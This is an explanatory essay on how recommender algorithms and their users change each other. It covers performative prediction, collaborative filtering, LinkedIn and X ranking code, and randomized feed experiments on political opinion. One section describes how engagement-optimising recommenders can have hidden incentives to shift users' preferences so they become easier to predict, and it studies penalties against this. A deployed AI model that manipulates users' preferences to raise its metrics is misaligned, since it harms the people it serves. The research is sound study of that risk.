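These cases suggest a practical way to test whether an outcome depends on the combination of people and software: changing each while keeping the other fixed. The grid games that Bedau describes show why it helps to vary both. From the same random starting pattern, one small change to the Game of Life's rule makes almost everything die out, while another makes a chaotic mass of cells spread across the grid. Under either altered rule, changing the starting pattern hardly affects the kind of outcome, so the rule alone largely determines it. Under the original rule, however, changing one cell can alter everything that follows.

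The same test on a video site needs at least two versions of the software and two groups of people. The figures here are invented and show average daily viewing in minutes.

| | Viewers with similar tastes | Viewers with varied tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Same list for everyone | 40 | 20 |
| Personal list for each viewer | 42 | 45 |

Personal lists add 2 minutes for the first group (from 40 to 42) and 25 minutes for the second (from 20 to 45). The difference between these gains, 23 minutes, measures how much the software's effect depends on who is watching. If both groups had gained the same amount, the difference would be zero, and the contributions of software and audience would add up independently.

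The answer can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose one group's viewing time rises from 20 minutes to 30 and another's from 40 to 60. The second group gains twice as many minutes, but both groups watch 50% more. A researcher should therefore choose the measure before looking at the results, and have a reason for the choice.

The test also works for the two surveillance cases. If passers-by behave the same way when someone replaces the camera with an empty casing, the recording is not what deters them. If the officer names the same suspect whichever candidate list she receives, the software is not contributing to her decision. Comparing her choices across lists is better evidence than asking her, because she may not realise that a face on the list has influenced her.

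If replacing the people changes nothing, they may still be necessary to the function. Replacing every driver in the traffic jam with another commuter would leave the jam unchanged, but there would be no jam without drivers. To find out what the people contribute, the researcher has to bring in people who behave differently, such as commuters who leave home at another hour. It is also hard to keep either side fixed, because software applies what it learned from one audience to the next, and viewers keep some of the habits they formed on the old feed.

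People may also react to the test itself. Merton recounts the studies at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, where researchers varied the lighting to see how it affected output. Output rose both in the groups whose lighting they changed and in a control group whose lighting stayed the same. The researchers had overlooked how taking part in an experiment changed the workers' relations with one another and with the people in charge. Viewers may likewise watch differently simply because they know that a researcher has changed their feed.

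## How a recommender and its users change each other

The operator of a large site keeps retraining its recommender on users' recent behaviour, so both the recommender and its users keep changing. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which users' choices become training data, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training. The term "human-AI coevolution" means much the same as "coupling", but emphasises how both sides change over time.

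### One cycle of LinkedIn's feed

LinkedIn is a professional networking site with 1.2 billion members. Its engineers, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe the model that now ranks most of what members see in the site's main feed. One cycle has six steps:

1. **Gather candidates.** Several programs collect posts that a member might want to see, some from her connections and some from strangers. The ranking model receives hundreds of them per request.
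2. **Predict engagement.** For each candidate, the model estimates how likely she is to take each of several actions. One is to stay on the post for longer than a set time. Another is to like, comment on or share it. The model's input includes up to 1,000 posts that the site has already shown her, together with what she did about each.
3. **Combine the predictions.** The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
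4. **Show a ranked list.** It sorts the posts by score and applies some further business rules.
5. **Log the response.** Each post shown becomes a training record, labelled with the actions she took. LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of the records without a click.
6. **Retrain.** Engineers update the model every day with the new records.

*DRanker* (2026) describes the model that orders films and series on the Disney+ homepage. The model predicts whether a subscriber will engage with a title and for how long. Disney+ collects new interactions daily and retrains the model more than once a week.

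The operator chooses the weights in step 3, and they can matter as much as the predictions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the code that the social media site X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 posts and predicts 15 kinds of engagement, but the released code had zeros in place of the working weights. X published working weights in August 2026. Copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026).

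Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. For a second post, the chances are 4% and 0.5%. If only these two actions count, and a like has a weight of 1 and a copied link has a weight of 40, the first post scores 0.10 + (40 × 0.001) = 0.14 and the second scores 0.04 + (40 × 0.005) = 0.24. The second post ranks higher, although the reader is less than half as likely to like it.

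Some of the ranking comes from fixed rules. The 2025 code drops posts more than 48 hours old before scoring. By default, it also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply.

A LinkedIn member's response to a post affects her own later rankings because it becomes part of her history, and it affects everyone's rankings when the model is retrained. However, the site can record her responses only to posts it has shown her. If earlier versions of the model rarely showed her posts about farming, the next version has little data on how she would respond to them. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes an earlier stage of LinkedIn's pipeline, which partly addresses this by giving newer posts a bonus to encourage exploration.

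The records are also imperfect evidence of what people like. Hertel and colleagues found that a member who spends more than 15 seconds on the first post of a session is more likely to spend that long on later posts in the session. Her response may therefore depend on how much time she has that day as well as on the post.

### Collaborative filtering

The video site in the primer by Leslie and colleagues recommends videos that people with similar viewing records have watched, a method called collaborative filtering. In this invented example, a tick means that the user watched the video.

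| | Bread | Pasta | Soup | Chess | Guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Chloe | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Dev | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

A simple method counts how many videos Ana has in common with each of the other users: two with Ben, one with Chloe and none with Dev. To score a video that Ana has not watched, the method adds up the counts for the users who have watched it. Soup scores 2, from Ben. Chess scores 1, because Chloe adds 1 and Dev adds 0. Guitar scores 0. The site therefore recommends soup, although the calculation uses no information about food.

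If Ana watches the soup video, her row becomes identical to Ben's. Whatever Ben watches next will then score at least 3 for her, while chess still scores 1. Her empty cell for chess could mean that she dislikes it or that she has never come across the video. The more often the site puts cooking at the top of her page, the less chance she has to see the chess video and show whether she likes it.

LinkedIn's model is far more complicated than this table, but it too depends on other people's behaviour. It learns from many members' histories which actions tend to follow which, and applies those patterns to each member. Hertel and colleagues found that information about a post's popularity, which the model cannot get from the member's own history, improved a standard measure of the model's accuracy by 2.5%.

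### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. One of their examples is a recommendation that shapes preferences. Another is a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts that she may default, and the high rate then makes default more likely. Much of machine learning theory leaves out such effects because it assumes that the model does not affect the source of its data.

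In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people live with that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a single record Z. Three definitions follow:

- A model's **performative risk** is its average loss on the data that it brings about: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk.
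- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.

Testing whether a model is stable involves comparing it with other models on the data it produces, while testing whether it is optimal involves comparing the models on the data each would produce.

Suppose 30% of a site's users want videos on a topic without being shown any, and seeing the topic makes more users want it. The model predicts that a share θ of users want the topic, and the site gives the topic that share of the feed. The share who then want it is 0.3 + 0.4θ. At first the site shows nothing on the topic, and after each round the operator retrains the model on the latest demand.

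| Round | Prediction, and the topic's share of the feed | Users who then want the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 42% |
| 2 | 42% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 48.7% | 49.5% |
| Limit | 50% | 50% |

The process settles where θ = 0.3 + 0.4θ, which gives θ = 0.5. There the model predicts total demand perfectly, though it cannot identify which users want the topic. Only 30% wanted the topic beforehand, but an analyst who saw only the final figures might conclude that the software had measured what the audience already wanted. With users on whom exposure had a quarter of the effect (0.1 instead of 0.4), the same software would settle at 33%. The 50% figure therefore depends on both the users and the software, as the substitution test requires. It is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, however, because a one-line formula gives the answer without a simulation.

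Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures people's sensitivity to the model as the furthest the data can move when the model's parameters θ change by one unit. The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change, and the loss curves upwards by at least γ as the model moves away from the best fit. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 under this condition, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

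With squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 2, and ε in the example is 0.4. The distance from 50% should therefore shrink to 0.4 times its previous size each round, and it does, from 20 percentage points to 8 and then 3.2. If each extra point of exposure created 1.2 points of demand, the condition would fail, and demand would climb until all users wanted the topic.

Sometimes retraining never settles on a stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome flips when the prediction reaches one half. On a video site, everyone might want a topic while it fills less than half of the feed, and nobody might want it once it fills half or more. A model trained when everyone wants the topic fills the feed with it, so nobody wants it. The next model removes it, and everyone wants it again.

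*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (February 2026) shows that a random mixture of models can be stable even if no single model is. In the flipping example, the site could choose at random between a prediction of exactly one half and one slightly below it. About half the time everyone would want the topic, and no single prediction would do noticeably better on the resulting data.

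These results apply only loosely to real feeds. The original guarantee requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks generally lack. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, so their basic theory does not cover habits that outlast a change of software. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) surveys extensions of the theory to effects that build up over time and to several models that influence the same population. D(θ) is usually unknown, so an operator would have to run experiments to find out how sensitive its users are.

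### More similar choices

A recommender that learns from data it has influenced may also make its users behave more like one another. Chaney and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a simulation tool, describes the set-up. Each user picks one item from a list she receives. Her choice depends on each item's position in the list and her imperfect knowledge of how much she would benefit from it. In one version, the recommender trains once, while in the other it trains repeatedly on choices that its earlier lists have influenced.

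Chaney and colleagues found that training on such data made users' behaviour more alike than if everyone had received the items that suited them best. Users got no corresponding benefit. This can happen as it did in the invented table, where Ana's record came to match Ben's because the site showed her what Ben had watched, though she might have enjoyed the chess video more.

People can become more alike without their individual interests narrowing. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies and distinguished the variety in one person's choices from the variety across a population. If Ana watches only cooking videos and Dev only chess, a feed that gets both of them to watch both widens each person's range but makes their viewing alike. By contrast, Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical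 study by Jiang and co-authors in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed each user's interests. Larger pools of items and some randomness in users' choices slowed the narrowing.

A study of a music service's customers by Fleder and co-authors found that people who saw recommendations bought more and became more similar in the variety of what they bought. Pedreschi and colleagues cite the study as an example of observational research, which makes cause and effect hard to establish. People with similar tastes may have been more likely to use the recommendations in the first place.

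Some features of current feeds concentrate attention on popular posts, while others are meant to add variety. LinkedIn's use of popularity tends to send widely liked posts to even more people. Bekavac and Mayer found a step in X's 2025 code that adjusts scores to vary the authors in a feed, and Antipov reports that the August 2026 code gives new authors a bonus and counteracts monotony. Simulations of simpler systems cannot show the combined effect of these features, and a rule's presence in the code does not show how well it works.

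### Incentives to change what people want

A stable model accurately predicts the behaviour it causes. Another model might be even more accurate because it makes people easier to predict. This can happen in a second example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here with invented numbers and a football theme.

Two equally large groups of viewers choose whether to click on football videos. Without any influence from the feed, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would click. For every 10 points by which a prediction differs from 50%, the feed moves that group's behaviour 3 points further in the same direction. Repeated retraining settles on predictions of about 64% and 36%, which are correct. The optimal model instead predicts 75% and 25%, which is too extreme because the groups end up at 67.5% and 32.5%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.225 compared with 0.230, because behaviour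 further from 50% is easier to predict.

Ordinary retraining does not search for this model, because it treats the latest data as given. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the software's performance. It is revealed if the software would learn the behaviour at better than chance levels, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the software actually behaves that way. A short-sighted training method can hide an incentive that is present. For example, LinkedIn's model is trained to predict each action, which does not reward it for changing what a member will like next month.

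Software may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of bad luck or too little training. Krueger and colleagues therefore built extremely simple test environments in which software would almost certainly pursue an incentive once it was revealed. In some of these tests, an outer layer of learning that adjusted the inner layer based on its results was enough to reveal a hidden incentive.

An operator's engineers may act as an outer layer of this kind when they compare versions of a model and keep the more successful one. Hertel and colleagues report that LinkedIn's current model increased time spent by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, compared with its predecessor. The model could have raised these figures by serving members' existing interests better. It could also have shifted their interests towards posts that hold their attention, though such a shift would have to happen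 quickly to affect a short test.

A recommender that plans ahead to maximise long-term engagement has a more direct incentive to change users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences develop, then used it to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change them. It also penalised recommenders for moving preferences outside a range defined as safe, for example one based on how preferences would have changed without the recommender. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

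This approach relies on a good model of how preferences change, which is hard to check on a real site because the operator observes only behaviour. Choosing a safe range is also a value judgement. A viewer who discovers jazz through her feed may be glad that her tastes changed, while someone who develops a taste for angry arguments may not be. Longer viewing times would not distinguish these two shifts.

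### Users who train their feed

Many users try to influence their feeds, which the models so far leave out. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and gave participants different information about its algorithm. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons nearly twice as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported adapting their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't receive too much of it later. The experiment shows that beliefs about an algorithm can change behaviour, but users of an ordinary site have to work out for themselves what the software responds to.

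Performative prediction can include such users without describing their reasons. It assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly as the model changes, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains. Models of strategic behaviour instead start from what people want. In the version that Perdomo and colleagues use, each person weighs the benefit of a better result against the downside of changing her behaviour. For example, a viewer might skip a celebrity video she would enjoy now so that her feed has fewer of them next week.

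Her skip is then ambiguous. The operator may correctly predict that she will skip the next celebrity video too, but would be wrong to infer that she finds such videos dull. If the operator starts ignoring skips and relying on "not interested" buttons instead, she has no reason to keep skipping. Data from the old feed would then be a poor guide to her behaviour on the new one.

Strategic behaviour can improve a feed. After Twitter's earlier code release, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the formula gave heavy weight to predicted negative feedback, such as marking a post as not interesting. Users could therefore improve their feeds by spending some time marking posts they did not want to see. The article also warned that people might use the published formula to game the system.

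That risk applies to the weights X published in 2026, since users now know how valuable a copied link is and can ask their readers to copy one. X also released a tool that shows people the labels on their accounts or posts that might limit visibility. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes a company statement that the aim was to let people judge for themselves whether the system is fair. People who know about a label can dispute it or change what they post to avoid it. Publishing the rules therefore changes the behaviour that the recommender will later learn from.

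### Observing both directions

Most of these effects are easier to simulate than to measure. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that researchers usually have records of what users chose but not of what was recommended to them beforehand. Researchers also rarely know how often an operator retrains its software. To trace influence in both directions, they would need to follow the same users through many cycles, with records of what the site showed, how users responded and how the operator retrained on those responses. Papers like the one from LinkedIn now give the retraining schedule, but the operators still hold the records.

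Even with complete records, nobody can tell how much of the demand came from the feed without knowing how many users wanted the topic unprompted, which is 30% in the example that settles at 50%. An experiment can estimate that baseline by randomly giving some users a feed without the topic. But Pappalardo and colleagues point out that these users are not isolated from everyone else. They may hear about the topic from friends whose feeds are full of it, which would make the feed's effect look smaller than it is.

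## What feed experiments have measured

Several research teams have run experiments on live feeds, randomly assigning users to different feeds and comparing the groups' behaviour and political opinions days or months later. They most often compare an algorithmic feed, which a recommender ranks, with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Switching users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one has rarely changed their opinions, but an experiment on X suggests that switching them to an algorithmic feed can change what they think.

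### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between the two kinds of feed and gave them the algorithmic one by default. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They worked with the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

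At the start, 24% of participants used the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one. Roughly half of each group had to switch. The experiment therefore measured the effect of turning the algorithm on among 1,206 people and of turning it off among 3,759.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
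| Prioritised Republican issues, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed negative views of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Among people who began on X's chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised the priority they gave to Republican issues by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised their engagement, measured by survey questions about their use of X rather than by recorded clicks, by 0.14 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the typical distance between people's answers and the average.)

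An index of all the questions about policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone in the middle past about 5% of people.

Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. The same index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, again in a conservative direction, a change that could easily be due to chance. This part of the experiment had three times as many participants, so its estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations. Engagement fell by about 0.06 standard deviations when the algorithm was turned off. The asymmetry is less certain for this measure, because the margins of error allow for the fall to be as large as the rise when the algorithm was turned on.

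Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shifts in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably with Democrats.

### How an effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was turned off. Part of their evidence comes from a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts a participant would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common than conservative ones on both feeds, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The biggest political differences were in who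 posted. News organisations supplied 11.3% of posts on the algorithmic feed and 26.7% on the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27.3% and 21.5%.

The researchers also listed the accounts that 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 standard deviations) but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. People who had switched to the chronological feed followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who had stayed on the algorithmic feed.

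New follows change the chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues compared what the chronological feeds of people who had started on that setting would contain at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had not. There was no such difference before the experiment. But only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and most people in the study had started on the algorithmic feed, so this comparison probably rests on fewer than 200 people.

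If this explanation is right, part of the algorithm's effect persisted through the choices users had made, and a user could not remove it by changing a setting. The basic theory of performative prediction does not include lasting effects of this kind.

The explanation depends on following an account being able to change someone's opinions, and a separate experiment supports this. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers used quizzes with rewards to encourage young American adults to follow five video creators during the 2024 election campaign. Participants who followed progressive creators moved to the left on policy. A comparison group followed non-political creators, which helps separate the effect of the content from that of spending more time online. The quizzes gave participants a reason to pay attention that ordinary followers lack, so an ordinary follow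 may have a smaller effect.

The greatest weakness of the X study is that people's starting feeds were not randomly assigned. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older and more likely to be white, to be college-educated and to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits could matter. For instance, people who like to be in control might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it. The asymmetry would then reflect a difference between the people in the two starting groups.

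Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, so many of those who chose the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before. For them, the experiment measured the effect of returning to the algorithm after a break.

Of the participants with the browser extension, 89% were on their assigned feed, and 85% of the whole sample said they had kept to theirs always or most of the time. People who switched feeds would make the groups more alike, so noncompliance is more likely to have hidden an effect than to have created one.

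The findings come from active users of one platform in 2023, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the shift was conservative because the algorithm ranked posts by engagement and the most engaging political content at the time happened to be conservative. He argues that the same kind of ranking could favour another side elsewhere.

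Timing may also matter for engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed on X and finds that engagement would rise in about a third of months. The simulation has to infer whom people follow from their past reposts, so it is weaker evidence than a trial, but it still gives reason not to assume that results from seven weeks in one summer are typical.

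### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Before the X study, the main evidence came from a collaboration between university researchers and Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. Other participants kept the usual algorithm.

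The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on it than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the algorithmic group. The chronological feed also greatly changed what people saw. On Facebook, it increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from a base of 2.6% of the feed, and reduced uncivil content by 43%, from a base of 3.2%. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

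Three related experiments also produced null results:

- In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight attitude measures that they had chosen in advance changed measurably.
- Guess and another team removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, people saw much less political news, but their polarisation did not change.
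- In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election and detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates.

The academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 US election studies had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the work rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

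Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked internal documents, objected to the experiment's timing. In an interview published by Stars and Stripes (2023), she argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups, whose posts would continue to fill a chronological feed. She added that Meta had some of its strongest election safeguards in place by then. These may have made the ordinary algorithm milder than usual, leaving less for the experiment to detect. Gauthier and colleagues later gave a similar explanation to her point about groups for their results on X, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the null results on Facebook.

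### Separating first exposure from continued exposure

A switch-off experiment compares people who continue with an algorithm with people who stop. Both groups have used it before, so any effect that has already happened and does not fade will be present in both. Suppose that researchers follow new users through two periods of three months, and that the algorithm quickly and permanently persuades 5% of people of some opinion. These invented figures show what would happen:

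| Feed in months 1–3 | Feed in months 4–6 | Share holding the opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 40% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 45% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 45% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 45% |

Researchers who started in month 4 and switched the algorithm off would be comparing the two groups that had already used it. They would find 45% in both and might conclude that the algorithm has no effect.

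The four groups in the X experiment showed a similar pattern. For example, about 33% of people who stayed on the chronological feed had a negative view of Zelensky, compared with 40% to 41% in each of the other groups. But Gauthier and colleagues could randomise only the feed participants used later, because participants had chosen their earlier feed themselves.

A better design would randomly assign new users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed, then randomly assign them again some months later. Comparing users who had only ever had the chronological feed with those who switched to it from the algorithmic feed would measure the lasting effect of early exposure to the algorithm. Comparing those who switched with users who kept the algorithmic feed would measure the added effect of continued exposure.

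The same trial could test whether followed accounts sustain the effect after people lose the algorithm. Some of these people would have their followed accounts reset to the list from the end of their first day. If their opinions returned to the level of people who had never had the algorithm, the accounts they had added since then were sustaining the effect. If not, people had probably kept the opinions without needing reminders. The result would also help predict the effect of rules that require a feed without profiling, since such a feed may still be full of accounts that people found through profiling.

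The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán told Science Media Centre Spain that the X study covers only people who already used X often and does not show how the algorithm would affect a newcomer. Outside researchers would in practice need an operator's help to study newcomers to a long-established site, because they are hard to find before their first session.

Experiments in which people deactivate their accounts provide a rough substitute, because deactivation removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Iyer describes a larger one before the 2020 election, in which researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had some of them leave for six weeks. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the researchers' preset threshold.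 If followed accounts were sustaining a large political effect, these experiments should have shown it more clearly, although they could not detect opinions that people had already formed and kept.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed had more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and their effects could have cancelled out. An experiment that changes only one kind of content avoids this problem.

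For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged X's algorithmic feed as each page loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

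The trial ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people. Researchers observed participants for three days, then changed their feeds for seven. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. The other added more hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.11 degrees in the first experiment (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and cooled by 2.48 degrees in the second (confidence interval for the change −4.79 to −0.17). The true effects could therefore be negligible or about twice as large.

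Participants also reported less anger and sadness while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, and more while using one with extra hostile posts. These differences did not appear in the survey after the trial. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Unlike switching off the algorithm, demoting hostile posts with the extension did change people's feelings. One possible reason is that the extension demoted hostile posts even from accounts the participant followed, whereas a chronological feed leaves those posts in place. The extension also made a much more concentrated change than an ordinary switch between feeds.

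A larger trial tested whether such effects last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, most of them for several months between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives, some of which came from a competition among researchers. One moved up posts showing compassion or reasoning and moved down insults and moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

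Across all five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially those who received extra news.

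Polarisation was one of ten outcomes the team listed in advance, and testing ten outcomes raises the odds that at least one will be significant by chance. However, the estimates for all five alternatives pointed in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar small effect. A small real effect therefore seems more likely than a chance result.

The effects on viewing time were tiny and mixed. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X suggests that the company's own ranking was not maximising these people's time there. Operators of at least some sites may therefore be able to reduce hostility somewhat without losing their audience.

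### Engagement and stated preferences

Feeds that rank by engagement treat clicks and replies as signs of what people want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by asking people directly. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would show each of 806 users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. Users then rated all the posts in a random order, without knowing which feed each had come from.

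The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Reading them made users feel worse about those opponents. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political posts less (−0.18), so engagement was a poor guide to which political posts they said they wanted.

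Milli and colleagues then selected the ten posts that each user most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it left out posts from political opponents. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for might therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so they could not test whether users would have welcomed civil posts from political opponents.

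Audits like this one compare feeds at a single moment, and people's reactions to individual posts may not last. The audits may also miss part of the algorithm's influence, since users probably found some of the accounts in their chronological feeds through the algorithm. Milli and colleagues mention this limitation, and the later results from X suggest it is serious.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap with a different method. They asked 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified among those posts correlated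 negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a very slight match for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats in particular also replied to posts that did not. Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore receive more of them, argue again and receive still more. This feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational, and the engagement data came from just 149 participants. An experiment could test it by ignoring some users' replies when ranking their feeds.

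### How small the effects are

The case that feeds have little political effect is strong. The Meta experiments were large, changed several different features of the feed and found no political effect. Even on X, turning on the algorithm did not change partisanship or affective polarisation. The clearest reductions in hostility came from feeds that researchers had designed to reduce it, and were one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods of reducing polarisation, mostly one-off exercises, produced an average reduction of 5.4 degrees, although the review raised doubts about how long those effects last.

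There are also good reasons to expect small effects. Political content made up only 13.5% of Facebook feeds and 5.3% of Instagram feeds in the 2020 study, and people get political information from many other places. Nyhan and colleagues note that persuasion is generally difficult, perhaps especially during a bitter presidential campaign. Users' own demand also affects what they see. Milli and colleagues cite research on YouTube that found viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than recommendations.

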